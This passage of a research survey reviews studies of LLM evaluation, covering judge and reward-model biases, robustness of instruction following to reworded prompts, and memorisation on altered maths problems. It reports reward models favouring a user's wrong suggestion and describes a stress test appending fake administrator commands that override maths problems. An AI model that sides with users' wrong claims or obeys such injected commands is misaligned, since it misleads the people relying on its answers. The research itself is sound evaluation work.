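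For the strongest judges, the rate probably exaggerates the bias, because it doesn't count verdicts that change from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 for the worse and 118 for the better, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. But the check by the stronger model may have left cases that are easier after the rewriting, which would hide some of the harm.

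JudgeBiasBench leaves out familiar knowledge, which Zhou and colleagues consider an error of understanding and not a bias. In their example, a user asks what someone means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The wrong answer says that the person made an effort to start a conversation, as if the sentence were about breaking the ice. A judge that accepts this answer has misread the sentence. The distinction is useful because adding this kind of familiarity to an answer also changes its meaning. Some of the errors in EvalBiasBench and LLMBar, including the fish case, may therefore not come from surface quality.

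### Conflicts between style and human votes

Rewritten answers can be artificial, so *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) builds a test, Arena-StyleConflict, from real votes. It uses Chatbot Arena votes in which the voter preferred the shorter answer and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. On 1,000 such pairs, five reward models agreed with the voters only 32.8% of the time on average.

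The researchers selected votes that favored the shorter answer, and some of those votes were probably careless or a matter of taste. This low figure therefore doesn't mean that the models are usually wrong about long answers.

Their method, BiasReducer, then changes how a reward model uses what it has already computed. Such a model turns the instruction and answer into a list of numbers $h$, and its last step is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + b$. The researchers estimate a direction $c$ in which $h$ changes as answers get longer, and reduce the weight on that direction:

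$$w' = w - \lambda \, \frac{w \cdot c}{c \cdot c} \, c$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new weights ignore that direction completely. The method includes similar edits for formatting, confidence, agreement with the user and other features. It uses the answers and scores in a new dataset, but not people's preferences, to choose which edits to apply.

Combining several edits raised average accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 67.0% to 73.9% on the surface-quality part of JudgeBiasBench. The edits don't change $h$, so they gave the reward models no new information about the instructions or answers. Accuracy rose because the edits corrected scores that had given too much weight to style.

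But these gains don't show that the models became better at recognising good answers. As in LLMBar's Neighbor cases, a model can do well on both tests just by choosing the less polished answer, and 50.8% is about what guessing would give.

In a more informative experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to get high scores from one of the reward models, once with the reward model's original weights and once with its edited weights. With the edited weights, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. A second model also wrote shorter answers, with almost no change in quality. The preference for length had therefore not been helping the reward model pick better answers.

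### Which biases persist in newer judges?

Newer judges reject far more of LLMBar's wrong answers. Yang and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 judged 90.0% of the full set correctly. It must therefore have got at least about 87% of the adversarial cases right, even if it made no mistakes on the Natural ones.

The position and length of answers still affect recent models' verdicts. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts and the MiniMax M2 models changed 12 to 15%. They also padded answers with generic, harmless text. Their measure of bias towards padding was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

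In reward models, the preference for length can also reverse. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a wrong solution and both a short and a wordy version of a correct one. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised the wordy version and sometimes preferred the wrong solution to it. Three of the five models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Yet a small model from that family usually favoured the longer answer on another test, Arena-StyleConflict, and scored only 22.9%. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

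Fein and colleagues also found a bias against uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

The bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to remove. For each of the five reward models, the researchers selected questions for which it ranked the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction, much as BiasReducer does, reduced the length and uncertainty biases. But the same kind of edit, applied to agreement, couldn't make the models resist wrong suggestions without side effects, such as making them less willing to accept correct ones.

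## Do models stay reliable when an instruction is reworded or slightly reset?

GPT-5 met every demand in 95.9% of the 541 requests in IFEval, a 2023 test whose answers a program can check. A request might set a word count, forbid commas, or ask for a reply in the data format JSON. IFEval includes only one version of each request, so Dong and colleagues tested whether models that satisfy a request also satisfy very similar ones.

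The work began with a pilot on word counts, using 48 IFEval prompts that set a length. GPT-5-mini turned each prompt into a template with one blank for the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and another for the number. A program then combined each relation with all 76 multiples of ten from 50 to 800, producing 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts.

Qwen3-8B's success rate was very sensitive to the number in the instruction. Even changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, though the new request is no harder, since any answer that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. The model did worst with instructions that used "around". The larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

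### Nine cousins for every prompt

The full test, IFEval++, has 541 groups, each with one original prompt and nine cousin prompts. A language model wrote three cousins of each kind in the blog-post example: rewordings, added demands, and resets, which change a setting such as the word count. The marking program checks only the original demands when a cousin adds a new one, but it checks the new setting after a reset. If a demand has no setting to change, such as a request for JSON output, the reset changes the task instead.

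Some cousin prompts were bound to be faulty, so GPT-5-mini checked them all. It was given each prompt with the marking program's code and was told to reject the case if the two didn't match or the prompt's demands contradicted each other. To measure the share of faults it would catch (its recall), the researchers had a model insert errors on purpose. The checker caught 898 of 900 while they were refining its instructions, then 2,997 of 3,000 new ones. Accidental errors may be harder to spot than deliberate ones, though.

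Dong and colleagues also report a precision of 90.0% on the original IFEval prompts. This seems to be the share of originals that the checker accepted, because they add that many of the rejected ones were flawed. Precision normally means the share of rejected cases that are really faulty. They list 49 originals that they corrected. One required the letter "o" at least six times, while the program required fewer than six. Another required the model to repeat a request word for word, commas included, while avoiding commas.

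### Scores for whole groups

A model passes a group only if it passes every prompt in it, the same rule as contrast consistency. For the answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to $k$ cousin prompts,

$$\text{reliable@}k = \mathbb{I}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{passed}(y_j) = k\right)$$

where $\text{passed}(y_j)$ is 1 if answer $j$ meets the demands and 0 otherwise. The reported score is the average over all groups. In the table, each group of four contains the original and its three cousins of one kind.

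| Model | Original prompts | Four, reworded | Four, added demand | Four, reset | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, but its score fell by 17.5 points, or 18.3% of its starting value. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%. Rewording lowered scores less than the other two kinds of change did.

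The ranking also changes. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original instructions and 7th on whole groups. A model rises like this when its failures are concentrated in a few groups rather than spread over many.

### How much of the drop is chance?

A model can fail a group without being sensitive to wording at all, because ten prompts give it ten chances to slip. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time:

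$$0.959^{10} \approx 0.66$$

GPT-5's actual score of 78.4% is better than this baseline. One reason could be that some groups are easier than others. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of passing any one prompt in group $i$, whatever the wording. The expected score over $N$ groups is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{10}$$

Suppose a model passes every prompt in 73% of the groups and has an 85% chance of passing each prompt in the rest. It would pass 96.0% of single prompts and 78.3% of groups, which are almost exactly GPT-5's two scores, even though wording makes no difference in this example. A drop in reliable@k alone therefore doesn't show that a model is sensitive to wording.

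A better comparison is to send the same prompt ten times. Dong and colleagues did this for four open models, with random sampling switched on.

| Model | Original prompts, one run | Same prompt, all ten runs | All ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

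Repetition alone accounts for more than half of the drop for the three Qwen models and about a third of it for Llama. The remaining gap is 12 to 18 points, so changing the prompt also seems to matter. This split is approximate because in the other two columns the models always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling.

Some of the remaining gap may come from harder requests. The instructions for writing the resets specified "more challenging" versions, and an added demand gives the model more to do. Comparing a model's mean accuracy on the cousins with its accuracy on the originals would help check this. If the mean falls, the cousins are harder for the model or some of them are faulty. If the mean stays the same but individual results change more often than when the same prompt is repeated, the model is sensitive to wording.

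The main results don't include this mean, but a breakdown by type of demand comes close. Dong and colleagues describe the starting figures in it as standard accuracy. They must really be averages over all ten prompts in each group, because there are only 37 groups that ask for a title, and a figure like 98.9% is impossible with 37 cases. For GPT-5, the breakdown includes these results:

| Demand | Single prompts passed | Whole groups passed | Ten independent tries |
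|---|---|---|---|
| Title in double angle brackets | 99.5% | 97.3% | 95% |
| Word count | 96.0% | 88.0% | 66% |
| JSON format | 88.8% | 52.9% | 30% |
| Capital letters only | 80.4% | 44.0% | 11% |

A user who sends one such JSON request still gets a valid answer almost nine times in ten, even though the score for whole groups looks alarming. Which figure matters depends on the use. A company that handles thousands of slightly different requests may care a lot about the remaining failures, but the mean would be a better measure of how often they occur.

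Other tests of rewording have the same problem. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made changes such as typing errors and paraphrases to existing test questions, and divided the variation in a model's results into two parts. If $p_i$ is now the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, then

$$\text{total variance} = \text{Var}(p_i) + \text{mean of } p_i(1 - p_i)$$

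The first term reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects how much results change between versions of the same question. The second term made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran each version only once, so the second term also includes chance variation, and they call it an upper bound on the effect of the changes.

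A model that seems sensitive to a change in its prompt may vary just as much when the same prompt is repeated. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed closed models' answers about as often as asking the same question again did. Reordering had a clearly larger effect only for gpt-6-luna.

Turning off random sampling doesn't remove all the noise, because the server's calculations can depend slightly on which requests it processes together. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that reordering the same requests changed the grade on 1.3 to 1.6% of problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and on about 6% in MATH500, a harder set. Software that removes this dependence brought the rate to zero.

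### Flips on school maths problems

Maths problems make rewording easier to study because the correct answer stays the same. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM8K by replacing the characters' names or changing the number format, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a *flip* when a model solved the original but not the changed version.

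| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

This count leaves out flips from wrong to right, and the experiment has no control that runs the same text more than once. Even if the text doesn't change, a model with an 80% chance of solving a problem will get it right on one try and wrong on the next 16% of the time. It will go from wrong to right equally often, so its accuracy stays the same on average.

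Still, independent errors can't explain the overall flip rates. If a model has the same chance $p$ of answering correctly on both versions, the expected rate of flips from right to wrong is $p(1-p)$, never more than 25%. All three models flip more often than that, so their accuracy must have fallen on the changed problems.

It is less clear that rewording caused the whole fall. If Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 39.6% of the number-format pairs, it solved at most 60.4% of the changed versions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on freer paraphrases of GSM8K problems. Its mean accuracy was 84.8%, down from 91.0% on the originals. It would be strange if writing an amount as "5 dollars" did so much more harm than rewriting the whole problem.

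The marking may be partly responsible, because Han and colleagues asked for the answer after a row of hash signs, and a strict program could reject a correct answer for its format. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from rigid marking. The results varied much less when a judge model marked the answers.

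Faghih and colleagues report changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as well as mean accuracy. They tested 13 models on maths and factual questions, using a language model to write the paraphrases and two automatic checks to remove any whose meaning had changed. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the original problems and averaged 89.7% over all wordings. Its most common result for each problem was correct for 93.6% of problems, so many of its errors occurred on only a minority of a problem's wordings.

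All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K, which is too consistent to be chance. But some of the paraphrases may be faulty. Five of the strongest models, from OpenAI and Alibaba, all averaged between 88.9% and 89.7%, which could mean they failed on the same faulty questions. Human annotators confirmed that 92 to 98% of the paraphrases they checked, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing as the original, so a few per cent could well be faulty.

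### When the instructions conflict

A larger set of maths tests suggests that stronger models handle surface changes well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used a language model to alter 100 GSM8K problems in several ways, at five levels of severity. Of the 5,673 altered versions, 4,473 passed automatic checks for changed numbers or meaning. Those that passed include 389 unanswerable questions, which require a different response from the original.

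The table shows each model's accuracy on the other tests, weighted so that larger text changes count more. The first row shows ordinary accuracy on the unchanged problems, averaged over three runs.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
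| New layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Rewording lowered each model's score by less than four points. These small losses make the flip rates Han and colleagues reported look even less typical of newer models, although the three models they tested were also weaker than o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the weaker models in Golsefid's test, GPT-4o-mini had particular trouble with extra text and Phi-4-mini with typing errors.

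Conflicting instructions hurt all four models. These tests leave the problem unchanged but append a sentence that conflicts with it. The mildest level is a suggestion with words like "perhaps", the second is a hint to use the wrong operation, and the fifth is a command presented as coming from an administrator. Golsefid says a model "collapses" at the lowest level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unchanged problems. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the second level, Phi-4-mini at the fourth, and the other two only at the fifth.

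Some of these failures may not be mistakes. The answer to the original problem is scored as correct, but someone who writes a maths problem and then adds "ignore that" may want the model to do something else. An automatic judge confirmed that the added text didn't change the problem's meaning, but that doesn't show which instruction the model should follow. The added demands in IFEval++ avoid this difficulty because a model can satisfy both them and the original request.

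### What made models more reliable

Of the methods Dong and colleagues tried on IFEval++, sampling several answers to each prompt helped most. They counted a prompt as passed if at least one answer was good. With only three answers per prompt, the share of prompt groups that Qwen3-4B passed in full rose from 52.5% to above Llama 3.3 70B's 71.0%. The gains levelled off at about twelve answers.

In practice, this requires a way to pick out the good answer. The marking program effectively did that in the experiment. A user could write a similar program to check a word count or JSON format, but not so easily to judge the quality of the advice in a blog post. The large gains are also consistent with chance, since a model that fails a prompt once will often pass it on another try with the same wording.

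More reasoning before the answer also usually made models more reliable. GPT-5-mini improved the most, but Qwen3-32B became less reliable. Llama 3.3 70B ranked first among the open models, although it is not a reasoning model.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on 6,623 further cousin prompts, with answers from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the marking program, moderately improved its score on whole groups, from 34.8% to above 45%. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, lowered the score slightly. Direct preference optimisation, which also uses rejected answers, did worse than imitating only the good ones. But the training prompts came from the same IFEval originals as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the model may have become better at these particular requests without becoming more reliable in general.

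Dong and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts a model would fail, so that developers could choose safer wording in advance. They measured the chance that a prompt the model followed gets a higher predicted score than one it didn't, where guessing gives 0.5. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity just before they answered reached 0.76 for both, which is useful but far from dependable.

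Adding a line to the prompt telling the model that it was highly skilled at following instructions made no improvement.

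## Do models notice when a small change calls for a different answer?

A model can safely treat a reworded maths problem like the problem it resembles unless the change alters the answer, in which case the resemblance can mislead the model.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) alters the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a game show. In the usual version, a car is behind one of three doors and an animal is behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show an animal, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three.

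In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens one of the remaining doors that hides a sheep, and it is the ordinary one. The first pick was equally likely to be any of the three:

- If it was the wanted sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one.
- If it was the car, the host would show the ordinary sheep only half the time.
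- If it was the ordinary sheep, the host would have shown the wanted one, which didn't happen.

The first pick is therefore twice as likely to be a sheep as the car. Since the contestant wants a sheep, they should stay, but several models still answered "switch".

A model can fail a changed problem for two reasons. It may rely on the problem's resemblance to the original, and so repeat the original answer or use the original method where it no longer works. Or the changed problem may just be harder, and the model would have failed it even without the resemblance. Accuracy falls in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers can keep the difficulty about the same, compare the results with those for changes that leave the method intact, or check whether the wrong answers reuse the original answer or method.

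The sheep puzzle is an example of the first approach. It needs about as much reasoning as the usual version, so "switch" looks like a remembered answer. But this is only one puzzle, and some models may have reached "switch" through a faulty calculation. Avena and colleagues left another altered puzzle out of their comparison with the originals because it took a different amount of effort to solve than its original.

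### Two earlier tests

*DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science programming problems, includes an early test of this kind. It edits existing problems because models might have seen the originals and their solutions in training. Some edits change only the surface of a problem, while others change what the program has to do. Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time, solved 50.8% of the problems with surface edits and 23.6% of those with changes in meaning. This gap could arise because Codex relied on the problems' resemblance to the originals, or because the changes in meaning made the problems harder.

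Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, controlled the difficulty better. They used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. A program replaced one person's statement, or a small part of it, and kept the new puzzle only if it had exactly one solution that differed from the original one.

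For example, suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". Then A is the knight and B the knave. If B instead says "At least one of us is a knave", A is the knave and B the knight. The puzzle still has two people and two short statements, so it is about as hard as before.

### Simple and hard changes to the same problem

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of change to 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, keeping the text as close to the original as they could. Both versions have a different answer from the original. The original's method still solves the simple version, but the hard version needs a different, more difficult method.

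One original problem asks for the range of a function, meaning all the values that $y$ can take:

$$y = \frac{x^2+3x+2}{x+1}$$

The numerator factors into $(x+1)(x+2)$, so $y = x+2$ wherever $x \neq -1$, and $y$ can take every value except 1. The simple version divides by $x+2$ instead, so a factor still cancels, and the excluded value is −1. The hard version divides by $x$, so nothing cancels, and $y = x + 3 + 2/x$ can't take any value between $3-2\sqrt2$ and $3+2\sqrt2$ (about 0.17 and 5.83).

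On the hard version, GPT-4o followed the same steps as before, found that $x$ can't be 0, and answered that $y$ can be anything except 0. The example is flawed, though, because Huang and colleagues give the excluded values of $x$, rather than of $y$, as the answers to the two easier versions. GPT-4o made the same mistake in all three versions, so its method was already wrong on the original.

Another pair gives a clearer example. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The original asks for the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible trios and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order. The first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The trio must therefore be consecutive with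 the second presenter in the middle, which happens one time in three:

$$\frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{36}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this condition to three people sitting in a row and answered 1/12. When the researchers ran the problem 20 times, the model was right half the time. Only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind, even though the problem was chosen to illustrate the effect.

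### What the drops mean

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, which had to reason without running any code. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of them.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change | Fall from original to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
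| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 15.4 |

Every model did worse on the hard versions than on the originals, by between 5.4 and 31.5 points. This fall has two parts:

$$\text{original} - \text{hard} = (\text{original} - \text{simple}) + (\text{simple} - \text{hard})$$

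The first part, which measures the effect of changing the answer while the method still works, is small for most models, so they weren't just repeating memorised answers. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in maths, is an exception. On problems from MATH's training set, it solved 32.3% of the originals but only 7.3% of their simple versions. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple versions. It had probably been trained on the training-set problems and learned their answers without learning how to solve close variants.

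The second part was 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the drops quoted in the paper's abstract. They can't be attributed to resemblance alone, because the hard versions were designed to be more difficult.

### How many errors reuse the old method?

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues first counted the errors on hard versions where the model gave the answer to the original problem. These made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 13 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171. For 15 of the 18 models, they were under 10% of errors. This count can include coincidences, and it misses cases where the old method leads to another wrong answer.

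So they also read 20 errors by hand, and estimated that o1-mini had relied on a memorised problem or method in 40% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. If they read 20 errors from each model, the true shares could plausibly be from 19% to 64% for o1-mini and from 9% to 49% for Claude.

These figures give a rough idea of how much resemblance matters. o1-mini solved 263 of the originals and 219 of the hard versions, 44 fewer. If 40% of its 60 errors, or 24, came from reusing the old problem or method, solving all of those would still have left a drop of 20 problems, nearly half of the total. Added difficulty is the obvious explanation for the remaining drop.

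One of o1-mini's errors can't be explained by the difficulty of the problem. The original problem is to find all integers $n$ that satisfy an equation. The hard version has a harder equation and requires only the smallest such integer, which is 10. In 5 of 20 runs, o1-mini solved the new equation, found 10 and 13, and gave both as its answer. It had answered the question from the original problem, which wasn't in its prompt.

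Another experiment put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple versions and from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. o1-mini's score on the hard versions didn't change, because the example led to 24 new correct answers but also 24 new wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute such new errors to the example misleading the model. Some could be chance, since these models often gave different answers when given the same problem again. An unrelated example from the same branch of maths nearly always helped less than the original did, so the original's similarity to the altered problem was useful on balance.

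### Newer models

The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024. The project page by Huang and colleagues also covers DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but newer models have replaced all of these. Ordinary MATH problems have since become too easy to separate the best models. Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a sample of those problems, with 96.4% in January 2026, and the company no longer runs it on new releases. High scores on the original problems don't show how current models would do on the hard versions, because o1-mini scored 94% on the originals but 78% on the hard versions.

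*GTBench* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from another branch of maths, graph theory, which is the study of networks. It includes modified versions of problems, and GPT-5 solved every modified one. Five of Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed, four of them for the better. For three weaker models, including Llama 3.3 70B, every result that changed got worse. Accuracy across all five models fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

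*RIDE* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 do worse on competition problems after its edits, and treats such drops as a sign of poor robustness. But the edits are meant to make the problems harder, so even a model that solved each one from scratch would lose points.

### Turning a problem around

A test should be fairer if the change isn't meant to make the problem harder. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hid one number in a problem, stated the original answer as a fact, and asked for the hidden number. For example, "Three pens cost $2 each. What is the total?" would become "Some pens cost $2 each and $6 in total. How many are there?" A language model rewrote each problem to sound natural, then checked that it had only one answer and didn't reveal it.

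The researchers tested 20 open models on problems from six benchmarks and found that reversing the problems lowered some scores and raised others. On GSM8K's school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 52.1% to 41.4%, while Gemma 3 4B rose from 84.6% to 88.5%. On the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 41.8% to 28.9%, but Qwen2.5-32B rose from 4.6% to 36.8%. Some of the competition problems may have become easier when reversed, perhaps because a number from the text is easier to guess than the original answer.

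Zhao and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved in their original form but not after they were altered. Models from the same family, such as Qwen, shared more of these failures than models from different families. The researchers argue that if difficulty were the only cause, different families would fail on more of the same problems. This is reasonable evidence that something specific to each family matters, which could be memorised problems but also a shared weakness in, say, algebra.

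Some models gave the original answer to the reversed problem, which the researchers say suggests memorisation. The reversed problem also includes the original answer, which weakens this evidence because a model that had never seen the original problem could still copy the number from its prompt.

### Instructions that go against habit

A model can also get a request wrong by answering it the way it usually answers similar ones. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, tests this with instructions to do the opposite of what training normally rewards. One example is to give advice covering many aspects of a topic without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Unlike the cousin prompts in IFEval++, these instructions have no ordinary version to compare against.

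The researchers designed the questions by listing common features of the answers used in training and reversing each one. Experts wrote the first questions, language models produced many more, and experts reviewed the results. The final set has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Judge models mark the answers. Choosing the best judge and prompt for each type raised the judges' accuracy from 88% to 98% on answers that people had already marked.

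The table gives the total number of questions of each type and the percent scores of four models on the English half.

| Type | Questions | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 29.6 | 17.8 |
| Intentional flaws in the text | 86 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 38.0 |
| Code without comments | 198 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| Unconventional formatting | 82 | 68.4 | 72.7 | 47.5 | 30.3 |
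| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| Instructional induction | 154 | 70.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 39.0 |
| Instructions changed midway | 108 | 84.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 | 50.0 |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 85.2 | 61.7 |
| Overall | 1,012 | 75.7 | 73.7 | 67.2 | 34.4 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score. Models that reason before answering generally did better. For example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the ordinary version 40.3%. But the pattern reversed on question correction, where the question contains a fault. There the reasoning version scored 5.9% and the ordinary version 34.8%. A model that reasons at length may try to solve the faulty question instead of pointing out the fault.

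Habit plausibly explains many of these failures, particularly in formatting, where the task itself is easy. It is a less convincing explanation when models are asked for deliberately incorrect answers. Giving a wrong answer should be easy for DeepSeek-V3.1, but its score of zero may reflect training to be truthful as much as a failure to notice the request. *Inverse IFEval* also cites the poor scores of fine-tuned models, such as the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, as evidence that the test works as intended. A comparison with the same models before fine-tuning would make that evidence more persuasive.

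The researchers compare the instructions to the questions in an IQ test, which people rarely meet in daily life but which can still measure a general ability. They don't claim that the instructions are useful in practice. For the comparison to hold, a model's score would have to predict how well it follows unusual requests from real users. Some of the instruction types are useful in any case, since programmers do ask for code without comments.

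### Can a model predict that its answer will change?

A model that could predict which edits would change its answer could warn users about them. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested this ability in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* by comparing a model's predictions with its behaviour.

In one problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex therefore weighs 498 pounds, and together they weigh 623. An altered version adds a note saying that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset is 497 pounds. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3.

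In a separate prompt, each model saw both versions and was asked whether its final answer would differ. All three said it wouldn't, because they would ignore the note and use the stated relationship. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were wrong, since their answers did differ. The test compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't depend on whether 622 or 623 is the better answer to a problem that contradicts itself, which is debatable. Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models with themselves when they had them answer their own edited questions.

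The full benchmark has 17 hand-written edits to problems in maths, programming, safety and social bias. In one task, models predict whether an edit will change the answer. The eight other tasks include predicting the whole output and choosing which of three edits is most likely to change the answer.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If an edit changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng, Assis and Wang therefore subtract the score $b_t$ of the best fixed guess on task $t$ from the model's score $s_t$:

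$$\text{skill}_t = s_t - b_t$$

A skill of zero means the model does no better than the fixed guess. Of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, 0.147. This is far below the maximum possible average across the nine tasks, which is about 0.54. The researchers use a maximum of 1, but a fixed guess on a yes-or-no task is right at least half the time, so skill on such a task can't exceed 0.5. On the yes-or-no question about changed answers, some smaller models showed more skill than several of the strongest ones.

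Part of the difficulty may come from random variation. For the main ranking, the researchers ran each prompt only once. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models use random sampling, so their answers to the two versions could differ by chance, and no model could predict those differences.

The researchers also trained models to make better predictions, which required many more edits. A second language model proposed edits meant either to change the target model's answer or to leave it unchanged. The target model then answered both versions several times. If an edit didn't have the intended effect, the second model revised it until it worked or the researchers dropped the case. The resulting edits have a known effect on one particular model, but unlike in a contrast set, the edited question may not have a different correct answer.

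Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions on these cases improved average prediction skill for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. But the models didn't consistently gain special insight into themselves. After training, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, so the improvement seems to come at least partly from general knowledge of how language models respond to edits.

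## Can the same recipe train better judges?

To train a judge model, developers need pairs of answers with a label marking the better one, and they usually pay people for those labels. Mismatched answers provide them for free. Let $x$ be an instruction and $y^w$ a good answer to it. A language model alters the instruction to $x'$ and writes a good answer to that version, $y^l$. If the alteration changed what counts as a good answer, then for the original instruction

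$$y^w \succ y^l$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than". Nobody has to read either answer, so developers can make many thousands of these pairs cheaply.

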